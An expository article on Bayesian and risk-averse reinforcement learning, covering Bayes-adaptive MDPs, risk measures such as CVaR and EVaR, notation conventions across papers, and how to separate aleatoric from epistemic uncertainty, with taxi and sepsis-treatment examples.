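# Bayesian and risk-averse reinforcement learning: handling chance and model uncertainty separately

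## Background: decision processes, beliefs about them and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over many steps to collect a high total reward. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and acts again. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Most work looks for the policy with the highest average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives extra weight to cases where the total is low, because a policy with a good average can still occasionally fail badly. An agent seldom knows its environment, so Bayesian reinforcement learning represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it as data come in.

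The two approaches are combined because an agent can do badly through limited information about its environment or through chance. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of a navigation system for an automated taxi service. The system starts each day without information about the traffic, but after enough trips it can estimate which roads are busy. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings still delay taxis at random, however many trips the system has learned from. The direct route through the city centre has the shortest average journey time, but a trip occasionally takes extremely long because heavy traffic coincides with a run of red lights. A company that worries about unhappy customers may prefer a route that is slower on average but more dependable.

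The traffic in this example illustrates epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model of the environment is true, which more data can reduce. The lights illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew every probability in the environment. Each adds separately to the variance of the journey time, and the worst journeys tend to involve both.

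### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a problem like the taxi's is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the taxi, the state could be the junction it has reached and the colour of the light there, the action could be the choice of road, and the reward could be the negative of the number of minutes that pass.

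A policy $\pi$ can be more or less elaborate. In the survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the most general kind maps everything the agent has observed so far to a probability distribution over actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic one always picks a single action rather than drawing one at random. Running a policy for one episode produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their sum, possibly discounted:

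$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Setting $\gamma=1$ is safe only when every episode is sure to end. The return $G$ is random because the transitions are random. Its mean, as a function of the starting state, is the value function $V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s_0=s]$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rests on a recursion for this mean, the Bellman equation:

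$$V^{\pi}(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

The value of a state is the reward collected now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Suppose a taxi waits at a red light that turns green with probability 1/2 in each minute. Each minute gives a reward of −1, the episode ends when the light changes, and $\gamma=1$. The Bellman equation for the red state is $V=-1+\tfrac12V+\tfrac12\cdot0$, so $V=-2$, an average wait of two minutes. The value function records only this mean, although the return is −1 half of the time and −5 or worse one time in sixteen.

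To find the best policy one puts a maximum over actions into the same equation:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration solves the Bellman optimality equation by starting from any guess at $V^*$ and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. With $\gamma<1$, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Policy iteration instead alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to the actions that look best under that evaluation. Both methods work because an average can be computed in stages, by taking averages of averages. Among the common risk measures, only entropic risk shares that property, which is a major reason risk-averse planning is harder than ordinary planning.

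### A belief about the transition probabilities

Everything so far assumes that someone has supplied $P$. When nobody has, a Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $P$, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a posterior once data arrive. With finitely many states there is a very convenient choice of prior. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors $p=(p_1,\dots,p_k)$ with density

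$$f(p\mid\phi)\propto\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i^{\phi_i-1},$$

where the parameters $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ behave like counts. If the agent observes outcome $i$ exactly $n_i$ times, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\phi_i+n_i$. Updating the belief is a matter of adding.

One row of the taxi's transition probabilities covers entering the central road from the station, which has three possible next states: the road is clear, slow or jammed. A prior with all three parameters equal to 1 treats every probability vector as equally likely. The taxi then enters the road ten times and finds it clear seven times, slow twice and jammed once.

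| Trips observed (clear, slow, jammed) | Posterior parameters | Mean probability of a jam | Standard deviation of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.154 | 0.096 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.107 | 0.030 |

Each posterior mean is the corresponding parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, so after ten trips the estimated chance of a jam is 2/13. The last column measures epistemic uncertainty about this chance, which shrinks as trips accumulate, even though jams still occur on about a tenth of trips.

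The prior also keeps the estimate from following a small sample too closely. If none of the ten trips had met a jam, the raw frequencies would put the chance of one at zero, whereas the posterior mean would be 1/13, about 8%. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count this smoothing among the main advantages of the Bayesian approach. But for a road on which the taxi has never driven, the posterior is simply the prior, so the designer's assumptions enter every later calculation unchanged.

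A full model has one such row for every state and action, and a common assumption is that the rows are independent. This assumption is poor for traffic, since a jam on one central road makes a jam on the next more likely. The designer can instead describe the whole environment with a few shared parameters and put the prior on those. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, mention inventory control as a natural case, because the way stock evolves is known and only the distribution of customer demand has to be learned.

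### Planning when learning is part of the plan

The agent's belief changes as it acts, and the agent can foresee this. The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes use of the fact by putting the belief into the state. Its roots go back to work on "dual control" around 1960, and Michael Duff gave it the form now in use in 2002. With Dirichlet beliefs a state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, often called a hyper-state, is a pair $(s,\phi)$ of a physical state and the table of all the counts. When the agent takes action $a$ in hyper-state $(s,\phi)$, it moves to physical state $s'$ with probability

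$$\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}},$$

the posterior mean, and the count $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ rises by one. Nothing in this new process is unknown. It is an ordinary MDP, only a much larger one, and it has an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$V^{*}(s,\phi)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\,V^{*}(s',\phi')\Big],$$

where $\phi'$ is $\phi$ with the one count increased. Rigter and colleagues store the complete history of states and actions in place of the counts, which allows priors of any shape.

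The process differs from one that fixes the unknown probabilities at their posterior means, because its counts change with each trip. After the ten trips in the table, the chance that the next trip meets a jam is 2/13. If it does, the jam count goes up and the chance for the trip after that becomes 3/14. Two jams in a row therefore have probability 2/13 × 3/14, or 3.3%, whereas a model with the jam probability fixed at 2/13 would give 2.4%. Bad trips cluster because one bad trip is evidence that the road is worse than the agent thought. This clustering matters a good deal for an agent that cares about bad cases.

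Planning in a Bayes-adaptive MDP takes the value of information into account because it tracks how the agent's beliefs will change. Suppose the taxi has two trips to make today. The ring road yields a certain reward of 5 per trip. The central road is either clear all day, for a reward of 8 per trip, or blocked all day, for a reward of 0, and the agent gives each possibility probability 1/2. The central road's expected reward is 4 per trip, so an agent that ignores learning takes the ring road twice and collects 10. The Bayes-adaptive planner tries the central road first. That trip also has an expected reward of 4, but it reveals whether the road is clear. If it is, the taxi takes the central road again for 8, and if not, it switches to the ring road for 5. The second trip's expected reward is therefore 6.5, which brings the total to 10.5. The planner needs no separate exploration bonus, because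 the value it computes for the second trip already depends on what the agent will believe after the first.

A policy that solves the Bayes-adaptive Bellman equation is "Bayes-optimal": no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior. It still earns less on average than an agent that knew the true model from the start. In the two-trip example, an informed agent would average 13, and the Bayes-optimal policy averages 2.5 less because the agent following it has to learn which model is true.

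The equation can be solved exactly only for tiny problems. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of hyper-states reachable in $t$ steps at $|S|^t$, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states, so three physical states and twenty steps give about 3.5 billion. Most of their survey describes approximate methods. Malcolm Strens proposed one in 2000 that draws a single model from the posterior, solves it as if it were true, acts on the solution for a while, and then draws again. Another, by Richard Dearden and colleagues in 1999, scores each action by its expected value plus the expected gain from learning its true value. In the two-road example above, knowing the value of the central road would help only if the road is clear, and would then improve a trip by 3, so the information is worth 1.5. The central road therefore scores 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, more than the ring road's 5. This rule looks only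 one step ahead, so it can undervalue information that becomes useful only after several steps.

Bayes-optimal behaviour is still risk-neutral. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, describe the original Bayes-adaptive MDP as taking a plain expectation over the posterior. This objective permits the two-trip plan, even though half of the time the taxi collects 0 + 5 = 5 when it could have had 10 for certain, so a risk-averse agent needs a different objective.

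### Four measures of risk

A risk measure turns a random variable into a single number. For returns, a higher number is better, and a risk-averse measure lies below the mean or at least gives more weight to bad outcomes. Four measures are common in this field and can be compared on one small distribution. Let the return $X$ of one taxi trip have the following distribution, where the last column is a missed flight that the company has to pay for.

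| Return | 10 | 6 | 0 | −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The mean is 7.4. Throughout, the tail level $\alpha$ is the share of worst cases that a measure includes, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution.

**Value at risk** (VaR) is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\min\{z:\Pr(X\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Returns of 0 or less have total probability 0.10 and returns of 6 or less have 0.30, so $\text{VaR}_{0.2}(X)=6$. A drawback of VaR is that it marks where the bad tail begins but does not depend on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the missed flight cost 200 instead of 20, VaR would still be 6.

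**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) repairs this by averaging over the tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\text{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of cases consists of the 0.04 probability of a return of −20, the 0.06 probability of a return of 0, and half of the 0.20 probability of a return of 6. The CVaR is their average, (0.04 × (−20) + 0.06 × 0 + 0.10 × 6)/0.2 = −1. At $\alpha=0.05$ it is −16. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. If the return for the flight were −200 instead of −20, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ would drop from −1 to −37.

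Many papers define CVaR as the mean of $X$ given that $X\le\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$. This is equivalent for continuous distributions but may not be for discrete ones. In the example here, the shorter formula includes all of the 0.20 probability at 6, so it averages over the worst 30% and gives 1.33 instead of the correct −1. Simulated returns are always discrete, so the distinction can matter when reading code.

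CVaR has a second description, its dual form, that matters more for what follows than the first. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes, under the restriction that no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. The adversary wants the mean as low as possible, and the mean that results is exactly CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\xi}\ \sum_i \xi_i\,p_i\,x_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi_i\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \sum_i\xi_i\,p_i=1.$$

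At $\alpha=0.2$, the adversary can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 5. It raises the probability of −20 from 0.04 to 0.20 and that of 0 from 0.06 to 0.30, then assigns the remaining 0.50 to 6 and none to 10. The new mean is −4 + 0 + 3 = −1, as before. The mean of the worst 20% of outcomes under the correct probabilities therefore equals the ordinary mean under the worst probabilities the cap allows. Rigter and colleagues point out that earlier work used this equivalence to interpret the CVaR of the return in a single known MDP as either aversion to chance or protection against errors in the model.

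**Entropic risk** (ERM, for entropic risk measure) takes another road. It has no tail level. Its parameter $\theta>0$ sets how strongly an exponential function magnifies bad outcomes:

$$\text{ERM}_\theta(X)=-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta X}\big].$$

The entropic risk is the certain return that an agent with exponential utility would accept in exchange for the gamble. For small $\theta$ it is roughly the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and this formula is exact when the return is normally distributed. The trip above has variance 38.44. Its entropic risk is 7.19 at $\theta=0.01$, a little below the mean; 3.25 at $\theta=0.1$; and −16.8 at $\theta=1$, close to the worst case.

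Entropic risk has the drawback that its degree of caution depends on the unit of the return. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying the return by a constant $c$ gives $\text{ERM}_\theta(cX)=c\,\text{ERM}_{c\theta}(X)$, so rescaling the return also changes the degree of caution. Suppose the company starts to count in tenths of a point, which makes every return ten times as large, and leaves $\theta$ at 0.1. The trip's entropic risk falls from 3.25 to −168. Staying in the garage gives a return of 0, so the trip is no longer worth making after the change of unit. A value of $\theta$ therefore means little unless one knows the scale of the rewards.

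**Entropic value at risk** (EVaR) removes that dependence and brings back the tail level:

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{\theta>0}\Big\{\text{ERM}_\theta(X)+\frac{\log\alpha}{\theta}\Big\}.$$

The formula comes from the Chernoff bound, which states that $\Pr(X\le z)\le e^{\theta z}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$ for every $\theta>0$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives the expression in the braces. For each $\theta$, this expression is a level that the return falls below with probability at most $\alpha$, and EVaR is the highest of these levels. Because the supremum is over all values of $\theta$, changing the unit of reward only changes which $\theta$ attains it, and EVaR scales with the return.

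For the taxi trip at $\alpha=0.2$, the best $\theta$ is about 0.14 and EVaR is about −11.3, compared with −1 for CVaR and 6 for VaR. In general, EVaR never exceeds CVaR, and CVaR never exceeds VaR. The dual form explains the size of the gap. The adversary behind EVaR has no cap on any single outcome and is limited only in the total distortion, since the relative entropy between the new probabilities and the old may not exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. In the example, the adversary uses nearly all of this allowance to raise the probability of the missed flight from 4% to about 68%, a factor of 17, where CVaR allows at most 5. A company that switches from CVaR to EVaR for mathematical convenience and keeps the same $\alpha$ therefore becomes much more cautious.

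### Coherence

Which of these measures is a sensible one? The usual test is a short list of axioms, and a measure that satisfies them all is "coherent". For returns, the axioms in plain words are:

- If one return is at least as good as another in every case, its risk value is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to the return in every case adds the same amount to the risk value.
- Multiplying the return by a positive constant multiplies the risk value by that constant.
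- The risk value of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate risk values, so that pooling never makes matters look worse.

Some lists, such as the one Wang and Zhou gave in 2025, add that a return of zero has risk value zero.

CVaR and EVaR satisfy these axioms. Entropic risk violates the multiplication axiom, as the change of unit showed, and VaR violates the pooling axiom. For example, suppose each of two taxis independently has a 3% chance of an accident, which returns −10, and otherwise returns 0. At $\alpha=0.05$ the VaR of each is 0, because 3% is less than 5%. The chance that at least one has an accident is 5.9%, so the VaR of the pair is −10. Someone who used VaR to check the taxis one at a time would therefore miss this risk. CVaR gives −6 for each taxi and about −10.2 for the pair, which is no worse than the sum of the separate values, −12, as the axiom requires.

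The introductory text *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) links risk measures to robust MDPs through the theorem that every coherent risk measure is the worst mean over some fixed set of alternative probability distributions, called its risk envelope. The cap of $1/\alpha$ defines the envelope of CVaR, and the bound on relative entropy defines that of EVaR. If the envelope contains only the original distribution, the measure is the mean, and if it contains every distribution on the same outcomes, the measure is the worst case. Maximising a coherent risk measure therefore means maximising the mean against an adversary who can choose any distribution in the envelope. In a robust MDP, one likewise judges a policy by its worst model in a given set.

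Some methods don't need all the axioms. In their 2023 work on Q-learning, Wang and Zhou drop the pooling axiom and require only that the risk values of two returns differ by no more than the largest possible difference between the returns. VaR meets this weaker condition, which is enough to give the Bellman equation a unique solution when the risk measure is applied to the agent's beliefs at every step.

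### Which way the risk level runs

The literature has no standard notation, and the differences can reverse the meaning of a result. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) begins its appendix on risk measures with precise definitions for rewards, citing ambiguity in existing usage. Part of the confusion comes from finance, where the random variable is usually a loss. High values are then bad, the dangerous tail is on the right, and the inequality in the pooling axiom is reversed. Papers on returns often keep the financial vocabulary, so "convex risk measure" may refer to a function that is concave when applied to returns.

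Differences in how papers define the risk level are more likely to mislead readers. Wang and Zhou used a small $\alpha$ for caution in 2023 and a large $\alpha$ in 2025. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also follows the second convention, with CVaR equal to the mean at level 0 and the worst case at level 1. Hau and colleagues write the confidence level as $\beta$ and use $\alpha$ for the parameter of entropic risk.

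| Work | Symbol for the level | Most cautious near | Tail level α as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues, 2021 | α | 0 | α |
| Wang and Zhou, 2023 | α | 0 | α |
| *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, 2025 | α | 0 | α |
| *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026 | λ | 0 | λ |
| Hau and colleagues, 2022 | β | 1 | 1 − β |
| Wang and Zhou, 2025 | α | 1 | 1 − α |
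| *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, 2026 | α | 1 | 1 − α |

For the taxi trip, "CVaR at level 0.05" is −16 under the convention of the first rows, which averages over the worst twentieth of cases. Under the convention of the last rows, it is 7.26, the average over everything except the best twentieth, which is barely risk-averse. Sign conventions also differ for entropic risk. The 2026 work on dynamic programming defines it without the two minus signs, so negative parameter values correspond to caution, while Hau and colleagues keep the parameter positive.

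## Two sources of variation in a policy's return

The taxi trip used to compare the four risk measures had known probabilities. When the probabilities are uncertain, a 10% chance of failure can mean quite different things depending on how much of it comes from luck and how much from ignorance. Three options that each pay 10 on success and 0 on failure illustrate this.

Option A has a known failure rate of 0.1. Option B either never fails or always fails, and the agent believes with probability 0.9 that it never does. Option C has a failure rate of 0.05 with probability 0.9 and 0.55 with probability 0.1, so its overall chance of failure is also 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. In a single episode, all three options return 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Their returns have the same mean (9) and variance (9), and any risk measure applied to the single-episode return gives all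 three the same value.

### The law of total variance

The options differ in where the variance comes from. Let $M$ be the unknown model and $G$ the return. The law of total variance states that

$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the variance due to chance within each model, averaged over the agent's beliefs. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean return across models. The law of total variance follows from the definition of variance, which gives $\mathbb{E}[G^2\mid M] = \operatorname{Var}(G\mid M)+\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]^2$ within a model. Averaging this over the models and subtracting $(\mathbb{E}\,G)^2$ leaves the average of the variances plus the variance of the means.

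For option C, the mean return is 9.5 if the failure rate is 0.05 and 4.5 if it is 0.55. These two means have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25. The variances within the two models are 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 and 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75, and their weighted average is 0.9 × 4.75 + 0.1 × 24.75 = 6.75.

| Option | Failure rate (belief) | Mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
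|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 (certain) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 (0.9) or 1 (0.1) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0.05 (0.9) or 0.55 (0.1) | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 | 9 |

If someone told the agent C's true failure rate, the remaining variance would be either 4.75 or 24.75, not the aleatoric figure of 6.75. So the agent's estimate of how much chance there is in the world is itself uncertain. The same problem arises in engineering. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in practice. Wind loads on a building are random, but an engineer estimates their statistics from past records, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the model of the randomness also depends partly on knowledge.

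### Running the same policy many times

Suppose that a company fixes a policy and runs it for $n$ episodes in the same environment. Given the model, the episodes are independent, so good and bad luck tend to cancel. An error about the model is the same in every episode and doesn't cancel at all. The variance of the average return is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\Big)=\operatorname{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)+\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}(G\mid M)\big].$$

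| Standard deviation of the average return | 1 episode | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Option B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Option C | 3 | 1.52 | 1.50 |

Over 100 episodes, option A practically never averages below 6. Options B and C each do so about 10% of the time, which is the probability that the unfavourable model is true. The same formula covers 100 copies of a policy that each run once, if the copies share a model and their chance outcomes are independent. The outcomes are not independent when a storm hits the whole taxi fleet on one afternoon. The storm is still chance, but its effect averages out only over many afternoons, however many taxis there are.

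"90% reliable" also does not mean the same thing for all three options. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes a frequentist reading, in which reliability is the long-run share of systems that meet a requirement when many go into service. It advises that inputs meant to support this reading may need to capture only aleatory uncertainty. Option A fits this description, but option B does not, because nobody will ever observe it succeeding nine times in ten.

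This affects how useful reserves and hedging are to a company. If it runs option A for 100 episodes, the total return has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 30, so a reserve of 60 covers the shortfall in about 98% of cases. A reserve for option B would have to cover the whole 900. Spreading the episodes over several options like B helps only if the options' unknowns are separate. Using ten such options with independent models reduces the standard deviation of the average return from 3 to 0.95, but using ten copies of the same option leaves it at 3.

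Information helps with B far more than money does. Suppose a dependable alternative pays 8 every episode. A company that tries B once, and switches to the alternative if B fails, earns an average of 0.9 × 1000 + 0.1 × 99 × 8 = 979.2 over 100 episodes, compared with 900 if it always stays with B. Its worst case rises from 0 to 792. The same rule would only do harm with A, because a failure with A gives no information about the next episode.

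A trial of option C is less decisive. One failure raises the probability of the bad model from 0.1 to 0.55, and one success lowers it to 0.05. The epistemic variance falls from 2.25 to 1.69 on average, but it rises to 6.19 after a failure because the agent is then less sure which model is true. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty on average and in the long run, but a single observation can increase it.

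When trying an action could do serious harm, it may be better not to act. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation in Finite-State MDPs*, mention 2021 work by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues, who estimated both kinds of uncertainty to determine when to defer a patient's treatment. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, make a related distinction between safe exploration, which deals with dangers in the environment, and their own subject, the danger of acting on unreliable estimates. The latter danger diminishes as data accumulate.

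### Computing both parts in a finite MDP

The split takes only a few lines of arithmetic with two outcomes and two models. It is harder in an MDP with hundreds of states, where the return depends on a long chain of transitions and there are infinitely many candidate models. Valdettaro and Faisal handle this case for a fixed policy and a fixed data set. They assume that the rewards are known and depend only on the state, and that the unknown transition probabilities have independent Dirichlet posteriors. Their algorithm has four steps.

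1. Draw $N$ complete models from the posterior. In each model, combine the transition probabilities with the policy to obtain a matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under that policy.

2. Compute the mean return from every state. In vector form the Bellman equation is $v=r+\gamma Tv$, a set of linear equations with the solution $v=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

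3. Compute the variance of the return from every state. The return from state $i$ is $r_i$ plus $\gamma$ times the return from whatever state $j$ comes next. Its variance therefore has one part from the choice of the next state and another from everything that happens afterwards. The law of total variance applies again, with the next state in the place of the model, and gives $\text{var}=u+\gamma^2T\,\text{var}$, where
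$$u_i=\sum_jT_{ij}\,(r_i+\gamma v_j)^2-v_i^2.$$
The solution is $\text{var}=(I-\gamma^2T)^{-1}u$, a formula that Matthew Sobel published in 1982.

4. Combine the $N$ models. The average of the means estimates the policy's expected return under the posterior, the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part.

The red light from the background section illustrates these steps. (The algorithm assumes $\gamma<1$, but the formulas also work with $\gamma=1$ here.) If the light changes with probability 1/2 in each minute, the mean return is −2, as before. The next state is red or finished with equal probability, so $u=\tfrac12(-1-2)^2+\tfrac12(-1)^2-(-2)^2=1$, and the variance is $1/(1-\tfrac12)=2$. If the light changes with probability 1/4 instead, the mean is −4 and the variance is 12. If an agent gives each model probability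 1/2, the aleatoric variance is 7, the average of 2 and 12, and the epistemic variance is 1, the variance of the means −2 and −4. The total variance is 8.

The linear equations replace simulation within each model. The alternative is to simulate many episodes in every sampled model and measure how their returns vary, which is roughly what Joshi and colleagues did. With $\gamma=0.999$, distant rewards still count, so the episodes have to be long. If no reward exceeds 1 and the error may not exceed 0.001, Valdettaro and Faisal's bound requires at least about 13,800 steps per episode, and they expect to need on the order of 100,000. The exact solution requires a matrix inversion for each sampled model. The work grows with the cube of the number of states, so twice as many states take about eight times as long.

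The mean and variance don't fully describe the distribution of returns. Variance treats unexpectedly good returns the same as bad ones, and two policies with the same mean and variance can have very different worst cases. The output shows where the uncertainty comes from but isn't enough to compute a risk measure such as CVaR.

### Choosing a policy under the same posterior

Valdettaro and Faisal also search for a policy. In this search they maximise the mean return averaged over the posterior and ignore both variances, so it is risk-neutral. They restrict the search to policies that depend only on the current state, because clinicians don't want a system that experiments on patients to learn.

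Even when the goal is only to maximise the mean return, the best policy without memory can be a random one, as a casino example shows. A player pays 1 for every round in the casino and in each round can either leave or play. A win pays 10 in the next round and ends the game, while a loss leads to another round. The machine either always wins or always loses, each with probability 1/2, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$. Always playing has a mean return of −45.55, because the player pays forever if the machine is a losing one. Leaving at once gives −1. The best policy without memory plays with a probability of about 0.69 in each round and has a mean of about 1.34, because randomising ensures that the player eventually leaves. A player with a memory could play once and leave after a loss, for a mean of about 3.46.

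Value iteration finds only deterministic policies, so it can't solve problems of this kind. The two researchers use gradient steps instead. They draw a batch of models from the posterior, compute the policy's mean return in each with the formula in step 2, and differentiate the average of these means with respect to the policy's action probabilities. Then they adjust the probabilities slightly and repeat with a fresh batch. The procedure leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

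### Results on grids, random environments and hospital records

The first experiments use a small grid with a goal on one side and a cliff of failure states. At every step, the agent has a fixed probability of being pushed down, whatever action it takes. Valdettaro and Faisal collected data by placing the agent on random squares and recording the results of random actions. They then evaluated the policy that would be best if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. The epistemic standard deviation shrank as the data set grew, and, as expected, the aleatoric standard deviation was higher when pushes were more likely.

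For comparison, Valdettaro and Faisal ran a method based on an ensemble of neural networks, proposed by Paul Festor and colleagues in 2021. Its epistemic uncertainty was low at the end of training whatever the size of the data set, even with 25 recorded transitions in a grid that has 80. They explain that disagreement within the ensemble reflects how far training has progressed, not ignorance of the dynamics. An output called "epistemic uncertainty" may not respond to missing data, and varying the size of the data set is a simple way to check.

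The two researchers then compared four policies on the grid, with a push probability of 0.25 and 50 generated data sets of each size. One policy is optimal for the observed frequencies and another for the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. A third uses a 2010 approximation by Erick Delage and Shie Mannor that is accurate only when the posterior uncertainty is small. The fourth, from the gradient method, most consistently had the highest posterior value, and its advantage was clearest on small data sets.

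A policy with a high posterior value can still perform poorly in the true environment, so the next experiment measured performance in both. Each environment had 5 states and 5 actions, with transition probabilities drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution and rewards from a standard normal. The data contained between 1 and 10 observations of each state-action pair, with 250 environments for each of these ten sizes. The gradient policy again did best with few data, both on the posterior and in the true environment. With more data, the policies based on observed frequencies and posterior means improved greatly, and the posterior-mean policy was sometimes slightly better than the gradient policy. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the method because the environments came from the kind of prior it assumes.

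The third application is the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), which recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care. It uses a public database of hospital records called MIMIC-III, and groups patients' conditions into 752 states and treatments into 25 actions. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies. With $\gamma=0.999$, the value of a state is close to the patient's probability of survival. Valdettaro and Faisal followed the original system in excluding any action that appears fewer than 5 times in the records for a given state.

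The prior mattered a great deal here. The first version gave every possible next state the same Dirichlet parameter, 0.072, which was the value that best fitted the data. Over 752 states, this adds up to a weight of about 54 observations. For a treatment with 5 recorded uses, the prior therefore supplies more than 90% of the posterior mean, and the agent treats the result as almost random. For a patient in a bad state, a treatment that has failed in all of its few trials can then look better than one that has occasionally succeeded over many trials, because the prior assigns so much probability to good outcomes that nobody has observed.

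Valdettaro and Faisal then tried a more conservative prior, which allows only the next states seen in the data, plus death, and gives each a parameter of 1. If a treatment led to the same non-fatal state all 5 times it was used, the probability of death in the next step is still 1/7 under this prior. Under the conservative model, the gradient policy had a posterior value about 2.1% higher than the original system's policy when averaged over the states, and 17.8% higher in the state with the largest gain. Both figures compare policies inside the fitted model, so they are not evidence about how many patients would survive. Valdettaro and Faisal call the sensitivity to the prior a key limitation.

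The hospital returns, like those of options A, B and C, are nearly always 0 or 1. If the mean is $m$, the total variance is therefore close to $m(1-m)$, whatever its source. Once we have estimated the survival probability, we learn almost nothing more from the total variance here. The useful information is how much of it comes from chance and how much from model uncertainty.

### Does the split depend on the model?

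The most common objection to the distinction is that it depends on what the designer puts into the model. Suppose that trips on the central road fail at a rate of 0.05 in normal traffic and 0.55 in heavy traffic, and that traffic is heavy on one day in ten. A designer who leaves traffic out of the model will, with enough data, find a failure rate of 0.1 and conclude that the road is option A, with all of the variance due to chance. Another designer models the same road but includes each day's traffic as a condition unknown to the agent. That agent faces option C every morning, and 2.25 of the variance is due to ignorance.

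One can repeat the exercise with almost any source of chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss, the textbook case of chance until one knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result. It concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, likewise notes that collecting more examples of the same kind can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. In the taxi example, a traffic report would provide such a feature.

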